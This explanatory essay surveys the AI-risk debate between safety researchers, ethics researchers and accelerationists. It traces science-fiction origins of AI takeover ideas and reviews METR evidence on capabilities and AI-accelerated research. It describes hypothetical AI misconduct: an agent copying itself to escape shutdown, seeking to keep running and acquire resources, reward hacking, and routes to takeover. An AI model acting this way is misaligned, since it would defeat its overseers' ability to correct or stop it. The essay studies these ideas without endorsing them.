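# Whether AI safety gives too much weight to science-fiction scenarios, and its dispute with the accelerationists

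## Who are the camps, and what do they disagree about?

Researchers, companies, campaigners and politicians disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most and how fast companies should build it. The debate reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, but the research communities involved are older. One of them, the AI safety community, consists of researchers, funders and advocates who worry mainly about people misusing highly capable AI or losing control of it. Some critics say this community mistakes science fiction for evidence and neglects the damage AI already does. Its other opponents, the accelerationists, want companies to develop AI faster, with little or no new regulation.

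Part of the argument is about harms that already happen, such as someone using an AI tool to turn an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a sexual image and sending it round the office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, says the use of AI for intimate imagery, scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common it is.

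The feared catastrophe begins when a company trains a system more capable than any human expert, connects it to the internet, and discovers that it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Engineers try to shut it down but fail because it has already copied itself to other machines. In the worst versions, humanity goes extinct.

Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes, surveillance and harm to vulnerable users. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that may fall short of existential. If someone used AI to design a virus and the resulting pandemic killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

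The feared scenario involves both misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can be trivial, as in an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Anyone could have switched off the coin-collecting agent, but the feared scenario involves a misaligned system that is too capable to stop.

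Official definitions of loss of control differ in strictness. Bengio and colleagues require that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A temporary loss of control, such as a system ignoring its operators for an afternoon, would therefore meet only the European definition.

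People use these words more loosely in public argument. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), counts misinformation, bias and privacy violations among AI's "catastrophic risks to society". According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" itself once meant practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The choice of words can also imply a judgement. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that reserving "safety" for extinction risks implies that biased policing software is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

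### Two disputes, four groups

People often merge two separate disputes. One is about which harms should come first. It divides the AI safety community from the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed AI. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace this dispute to how each side explains the damage a system does. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions and historical inequalities that the system reproduces. Many on the ethics side also argue that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument. Some on the safety side answer that fixing only today's harms would achieve little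 if the risk of catastrophe remained.

The other dispute is about speed. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that whether to slow down or speed up AI development was a central moral question, alongside arguments about how developers make AI and whether it is a tool or something like a mind. A person's view on priorities doesn't determine their view on speed. For example, someone can fear extinction and still run an AI company, or oppose the rapid spread of AI because of its effects on workers without ever thinking about extinction.

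Those who expect catastrophe, or consider it a serious possibility, put existential risk first, and most would slow AI down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, began issuing public warnings after ChatGPT appeared. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Axios reported, and thinks that otherwise things will go "really, really great". Opponents call all of these people doomers, a usually derogatory name for people who think an AI catastrophe is likely. They also call Amodei a hypocrite for building the technology.

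The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, stress present harms. Their views on how fast AI should advance are harder to place, because some of them reject the terms of the question. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, because it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. If that is right, "how fast should AI go?" has no single answer. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call "responsible use" an untenable middle ground, because they think the problems lie in the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence.

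Accelerationists take their name and slogans from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, as their leading representatives, and puts Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia in the same camp. Accelerationists think both groups of worriers exaggerate. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen urged everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and, in the same argument, dismissed attempts to curb bias and hate speech in AI as imposing a "niche morality".

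A smaller group expects AI to change society gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, and use the word only to reject the idea that AI is best understood as something like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. They take a middle position on speed, because they think slowing down can buy valuable time but becomes an obstacle when the aim is to preserve everything as it is. Their priority is a broad set of defences, with most new effort going into society's ability to absorb shocks.

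The two axes leave out the large question of how powerful AI will become and how soon, and the alliances change on this question. Someone who doubts that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is coming will think Yudkowsky and Andreessen are wrong for the same reason. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a worldview in which superintelligence overcomes every practical obstacle. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and trace the visions of both camps to one bundle of futurist philosophies, which they call TESCREAL. The magazine Prospect uses the term to explain both accelerationists and people who fear catastrophe.

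### How the camps formed

The field of AI safety grew out of philosophy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces it to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky and to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system could turn out so well or so badly that researchers must work on controlling it before it exists. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by machine-learning researchers, set out five engineering problems based on this worry. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task.

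Fairness research developed alongside AI safety, drawing on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT and AIES, gave its researchers a place to present their work. The two fields now produce about the same number of papers. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two.

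Most outsiders first heard of the quarrel in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. Bristow and colleagues report that another group of researchers, who were also trying to reduce AI's harms, said the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing to people. Roytburg and Miller list support for the pause among the signs that the two groups agree, which is hard to reconcile with that criticism.

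In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). Unlike the pause letter, the statement took no position on how fast AI should be developed, so executives could sign it and continue building.

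In June 2023, Fortune described "at least three extremes" in the AI debate. Schneier also identified three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. In mid-September 2026, days after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the news agency AFP wrote in an article carried by eNCA that the debate had "hardened into warring camps", with large technology companies forming a cautious middle.

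### Why two camps are too few

Sorting people into camps helps newcomers but is unfair to many of the people sorted. Bristow and colleagues describe the two stereotypes in order to challenge them. The stereotypical ethics person cares about bias and inequality, sees the problems as social, and regards recent AI progress as hype. The stereotypical safety person cares about extinction, sees the problems as technical, believes the hype, and subscribes to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

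They conclude that some of the contrast is real. They think the root difference may be how likely people consider AI that nobody can control, because this affects how urgent they think the matter is, how they would divide resources, and even whether they credit the other side with good faith. They also find a difference in values, with safety research leaning towards the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research towards those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

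Sorting people into two camps fails because they also disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, whether a global AI race exists, whether AI companies hold too much power and whether those companies profit from talk of extinction. Their answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Political party does not sort them either. Bristow and colleagues find that both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Their evidence is a reading of the public debate, so it does not show how many people the stereotypes misdescribe.

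Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, is one of them. He helped start the wave of copyright lawsuits against AI companies and is co-counsel in eight, which seems to put him with those who stress present harms. But Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, also takes seriously the risk of a catastrophe from failed alignment. He thinks this is much more likely than a catastrophe caused by the malignant machine of science fiction, and complains that science-fiction scenarios mainly serve as "a vessel for fear" and point to no realistic policy.

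Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of research collaborations stay inside one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These three percentages fit together exactly if every author counted belongs to one field or the other. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that touched both fields, so the calculation seems either to omit these mixed authors or to assign each of them to one field. Either way, it makes the gap look sharper than it is. The 51% may itself be too high, because a single keyword from the other field's list was enough to class a paper, and so its author, as mixed. The fields are separate social circles, with a large but uncertain number of researchers in between.

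### What "overweight" could mean

The charge that AI safety gives too much weight to science-fiction scenarios combines several complaints, most of which Bristow and colleagues catalogued. One is that safety researchers assign high probabilities to disaster without evidence. Another is that extinction has "hijacked" a conversation in which journalists and officials would otherwise discuss discrimination or surveillance. A third is that donors and universities fund work on hypothetical systems while research on existing ones is underfunded. Critics also fear that legislators who worry about future superintelligence will write rules for it and leave today's products alone.

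The complaint that science-fiction scenarios get too much weight can be about belief, attention, money or law, and each version needs its own evidence. Whether people believe the scenarios too readily depends on the arguments and experiments behind them. Researchers can measure attention by counting headlines and hearings, and money by adding up grants, but calling either excessive requires a view of how much the risk deserves. The complaint about law depends on what statutes require and whom they protect.

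The answers can also differ. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% will think Amodei's estimate is far too high, but may still think the world spends too little on preventing extinction. Newspapers may give extinction more space than it merits while parliaments pass laws almost entirely about fraud and deepfakes. Safety researchers are responsible for their own beliefs and for much of how their field spends its money, but editors choose the headlines and legislators write the laws.

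## How much do catastrophic AI scenarios owe to science fiction, and does it matter?

One version of the charge is that people expect an AI catastrophe because they have absorbed stories about one. According to *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a blog post that attacks optimists and pessimists alike, the fear of AI grew out of techno-optimism, which it traces mainly to postwar science fiction, mostly filtered through films, television and comic books. This history is fairly easy to check, because many of the people involved wrote down where they got their ideas. Its significance depends on how they used the fiction. People can reasonably get an idea from a novel or use a novel to explain one, but they make a mistake if they treat its events as evidence.

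### From Butler to the pulp magazines

Histories of AI risk usually begin with a letter about machines and evolution that Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote to the Christchurch *Press* in June 1863. *History of AI Risk Thought*, a page by pedrochaves on the AI safety community's own Alignment Forum, starts there too. Butler had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* and noticed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants.

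*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts that Butler concluded people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat humans well as long as they needed humans to feed, repair and build them, but he was less sure what would happen once machines could reproduce by themselves. In a passage that Integral World quotes, he proposed destroying every machine as the remedy.

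Butler turned the idea into fiction only later, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he added that machines need not conquer anyone, because people already compete to build better ones for economic reasons. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics, described a learning machine made of wheels and bands. It could build slightly varied copies of itself, so natural selection would act on them. Marshall presented the idea to a Cambridge debating club, but it did not appear in print until 1994. Two people reached very similar ideas within a few years, which suggests that Darwin's theory and factory machinery were together enough to prompt them.

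Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which premiered in Prague in 1921 and gave English the word "robot", supplied the plot most people remember. A factory mass-produces artificial workers without feelings. After one of its scientists makes some of them capable of pain and irritability, the robots come to despise their makers and rise up. Čapek had the First World War in mind. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* describes his horror at its mechanical and chemical weapons, and quotes him saying that the product of the human brain had "escaped the control of human hands".

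American pulp magazines then developed the idea of machines that improve machines. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines design their own offspring and replace humanity. In John W. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), the inhabitants of a distant planet tell a thinking machine to make better versions of itself. Unlike Wright's machines, Campbell's provides for everyone, then leaves the planet for the inhabitants' sake when it sees that its care is making them helpless.

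### I. J. Good and the film that came afterwards

Scientists knew some of this fiction. In a 1951 talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, gave an argument for the prediction. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed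 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good admitted that novelists had made the point first. He remarked that it seldom came up outside science fiction, which was sometimes worth taking seriously. Most people leave these lines out when they quote the passage, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* restores them. Good based the paper, however, on a theory of the brain, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of neurons learn by strengthening their connections. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

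Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* reports that Good told an interviewer in 1996 that neural networks had prompted the paper. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. That work cannot fully explain the idea, because Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Good describing the "explosion" in 1959, a year before IBM's request, and adding that it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Nobody has shown where he first got the idea, and both his reading and his work with early computers are plausible sources.

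In the case of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, the scientist influenced the film. Good advised the director, Stanley Kubrick, in 1967, two years after his paper came out, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). The novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001* with Kubrick, used Good's name to explain how HAL could think, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Virginia Tech's archivists go further and write that HAL "presumably owed much" to Good, but they offer no document that shows it.

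Good began the 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Vinge and Yudkowsky

The link to fiction is closer with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. He argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would be a "singularity", a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He first made this argument in print in a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The best-known version is an essay he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored.

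Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He referred to fiction throughout the essay, but mostly to illustrate his points. He cited a Greg Bear story to show what enormous changes within hours might look like, and he argued against relying on rules like those Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competition would then favour machines without them.

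Vinge also described what would prove him wrong, which a novelist has no reason to do. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before anything "woke up". Still, he thought science-fiction writers felt the singularity's effects first, because they found they could no longer write plausibly about the far future. Writing fiction seems to have led him to the question, even though he answered it with hardware trends.

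In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls opening a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* at page 47 and reading that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down. He decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. This is the clearest documented case of a science-fiction writer's book starting a career in AI safety, although the sentence that persuaded him was a general claim about the future, not a plot event.

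Yudkowsky's early circle took Vinge seriously enough to argue with him. In September 1998 members of the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology, spent two weeks debating the singularity. That year, in a message titled *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky wrote that slowly enhancing human brains worked well in Vinge's stories because it left time for a plot. In real life he expected AI to reach superhuman intelligence first.

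The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later said it wanted rational analyses of AI risk, "not storytelling", and dismissed the idea of resentful robots rebelling. It thought the more plausible danger was a system indifferent to people that used up the resources they need to survive.

### Paperclips and AI 2027

Some stories in the AI safety literature are meant to explain a point, not to predict what will happen. In a 2003 essay, Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He chose a trivial goal so that readers would not look for a motive such as hatred or ambition. The example shows that a machine could do enormous damage without malice, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build a machine with a single fixed goal.

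*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, is harder to classify. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research at a fictional company, and in one of its two endings almost everyone is killed. The authors wrote it as a forecast, drawing on trends in computing, war games and comments from experts, and published some of their modelling alongside it. Those materials are evidence of a kind, which readers can check and dispute, but the dialogue and the invented company add no evidence. The authors noted that 2027 was roughly their most likely single year and that their median estimates were later, so a reader who remembers only the title will think they expected faster progress than they did.

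### What films did to two presidents

People often cite Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* as proof that Hollywood makes AI policy. In June 1983 he watched the film, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a break-in could really happen. A week later the general told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

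The film prompted the president's question, but his own officials answered it. The directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers, not with a computer that starts a war. Kaplan also found that the screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned of this weakness in 1967, so the film brought the president an expert's warning that he had not heard.

The case of Joe Biden is weaker. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting with AI executives that May, before the film opened in July, and the same Associated Press report described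 his alarm at fake images and cloned voices. Reed's remark is evidence that the film added to an existing concern, but not that it produced the order.

### Stories, public fear and policy

Researchers who study the wider effect of such stories have mostly not tested cause and effect. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined more than 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One pair is the hope of using AI to dominate others and the fear that AI will rise up. With Kate Coughlan, they then asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about all eight themes for a 2019 paper, *Scary Robots*. Only two themes, an easier life and a longer one, excited more people than they worried. The survey shows that the familiar stories make people anxious when a researcher describes them, but not that films caused the anxiety, since people who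 had never seen one might also dislike the idea of a machine uprising.

Newspaper coverage raises the same difficulty. Anthis and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles that found growing concern about losing control of AI and growing hope for its use in healthcare. The writers could have been responding to films, advances in the technology or each other.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Marc Andreessen, and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded. They argue that all three treat AI's course as already settled, and that this narrows the options governments consider. But they also find that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or refuse, which does not fit their argument well. They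 read only one text from each and traced no law or budget to any of them, so the effect on policy remains a hypothesis.

In an earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They warn that such promises can lock governments in, because a state that has invested needs the promised returns. The documents place AI within a long history of technological progress, so they are closer to an optimist's story than to *The Terminator*.

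### Does the origin count against the idea?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The atomic bomb, for example, appeared in a novel before it was built, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been wrong. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries drop atomic bombs on each other. The following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later said he had kept his patent on it secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean.

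The origin of a belief can still be relevant. If a belief comes only from a story someone made up, learning this removes the reason to hold it. The history therefore weakens the belief of someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator*, but it hardly affects Vinge's argument from hardware, which depends on whether its claims about hardware are right.

A better objection is that vivid stories make detailed outcomes seem likelier than they are. An outcome with two parts can never be more probable than either part alone, but people often judge otherwise. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's typical estimate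 was more than three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. Films about AI catastrophe can have the same effect, because they supply many such reasons.

Yudkowsky makes this objection himself. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 report in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* that he coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he points out that a novelist cannot write "I don't know". He tries to write an adventure in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A writer has to pick one, and each such choice makes the story as a whole less likely.

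He also complains that people take the starting point of a discussion from films. Someone who asks whether AI will imprison people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one very specific possibility out of a vast number. Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to narrow these down in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. A "100-bit" claim is one of about 10<sup>30</sup> equally likely alternatives, and 98 bits of evidence would reduce these to four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find which possibilities deserve attention, and people who start from *The Matrix* skip that step.

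People who know that a film is fiction can still treat it as historical evidence. Yudkowsky describes people who hear a proposal for a very smart AI and ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might mention a war in fourteenth-century Italy. He caught himself doing the same when someone cited a character from one of Vinge's novels as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character did not exist. Yudkowsky has since written parables and dialogues of his own, and readers have raised the same objection to them, because an author who writes both speakers also decides who wins the argument.

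The bias can also lead people to underestimate the danger. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they would be no fun to watch. Films need an enemy that people can fight. Someone whose expectations come from films may therefore worry too much about robot armies and be too confident that humans would win.

### The misalignment argument without a story

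The way to find out how much depends on the stories is to remove them. What remains of the misalignment argument is roughly this:

1. Companies will build AI agents that plan and act better than people in most fields, and will connect them to systems on which people depend. This is an empirical forecast.
2. Some of these agents will pursue aims that their developers did not intend. This is an empirical claim about what training produces. The coin-collecting agent shows that it can happen in a simple game.
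3. Such an agent will try to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any aim. That they help is a conceptual point. Whether trained systems will act on it is empirical.
4. People will not notice the problem and correct it in time. This is empirical, and depends on politics and company practice as well as engineering.
5. The agent will then kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future. This is empirical too, but nobody can test it safely.

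The argument depends on many factual claims about the world, and fiction cannot show whether experiments now support them. It does not require the machine to be conscious, resentful or evil.

Participants in the debate mostly disagree about these empirical steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Disputes about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

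LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. His comparison is a strong reason to doubt any guarantee of safety, but it does not show that disaster is likely, since people live with many technologies whose safety nobody can guarantee.

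Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker never stated, and that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. If listeners fill these gaps with scenes they remember from stories, those stories can help persuade them without anyone mentioning them. The study did not test this, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

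### Five steps and four routes

Suppose someone gives each of the five steps a probability of 0.7, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so this person should find the conclusion unlikely even though they find each step likely. At 0.9 per step, the result is about 0.59. A disagreement over whether each step is "likely" or "very likely" can therefore more than triple the final probability.

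These figures are not estimates of the actual risk, but five premises is a realistic number, because that was the median in the arguments Koçak and colleagues extracted. Pessimists used slightly more than optimists, 5.85 on average against 5.47, which would make their conclusions a little more fragile if every premise were equally doubtful. But many premises are less doubtful than others because they are definitions or statements of present fact.

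Sceptics have long argued that a catastrophe requires many conditions to hold, and that the failure of any one would prevent it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more complex. This does not answer the objection, because a chatbot that helps a fraudster today does not make it any more likely that all the conditions will be met.

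A better reply is that the sceptic has counted only one route to catastrophe. A terrorist could also use AI to design a virus, automated weapons could escalate a war, or power could gradually pass to machines in a way nobody can reverse. If four independent routes each have a probability of 0.05, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.19, so the general worry is serious even though each story is improbable.

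The total depends on whether the routes are independent. It would be only 0.05 if all four depended on the same conditions and always occurred together, and 0.20 if no two could occur together. Steps in a chain can also depend on each other. Very fast progress would make the first step more likely and leave people less time to correct mistakes, so estimating the steps separately and multiplying their probabilities may give too low a figure.

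Both calculations are easy to abuse. A sceptic can split five steps into ten, keep giving each a probability of 0.9, and lower the result from 0.59 to 0.35. A pessimist can list twenty routes instead of four, each with a probability of 0.05, and reach 0.64. The arithmetic can show whether a set of beliefs is consistent, but it cannot replace evidence about the steps.

### When a real risk sounds like a film

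The resemblance to fiction can also make people dismiss a risk too quickly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) suggested several possible reasons why technical researchers had written so little about existential risk from AI. One was that the idea first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that sensational media reports put some academics off. They did not measure this effect. Another was that computer scientists were not in the habit of discussing the harm their inventions might do.

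In 2004 Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, called Turing's predictions of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Oldenburg and Papyshev note that Andreessen's manifesto associates people who urge caution with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

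None of this is evidence that the risk is real, since people also laugh at bad ideas. But a scenario's resemblance to fiction is poor evidence for or against it. Writers have been inventing thinking machines since the nineteenth century, including some that exterminate humanity and others that look after it, so almost anything AI does in the next few decades will resemble an existing story.

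## What evidence for the scenarios now exists outside stories?

The misalignment argument starts from the claims that AI agents will outperform people in most fields and that some agents will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Researchers can now partly test both claims. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, no system resembled the ones he described. Companies now let AI agents write software, run experiments and use the internet for hours at a time, so researchers can examine how these agents behave.

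### How capable the systems are

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures their capability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon can do about half the tasks that take a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

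The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

The trend is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact, even if only a few people tried it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 20 hours might really be 9 or 46 hours. If METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler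 did not have the data to check this.

The bigger doubt is whether models do as well on tasks that require judgement. Developers train models by rewarding them for success, which works best when a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

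*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The measure is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. The gap suggests that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to ordinary research work. It doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the estimates are extrapolations.

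### Is AI speeding up AI research?

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines improving machines, and METR has looked for signs of this inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

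The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main benchmark gave 1.9, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

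Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small pilot experiment. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task and compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

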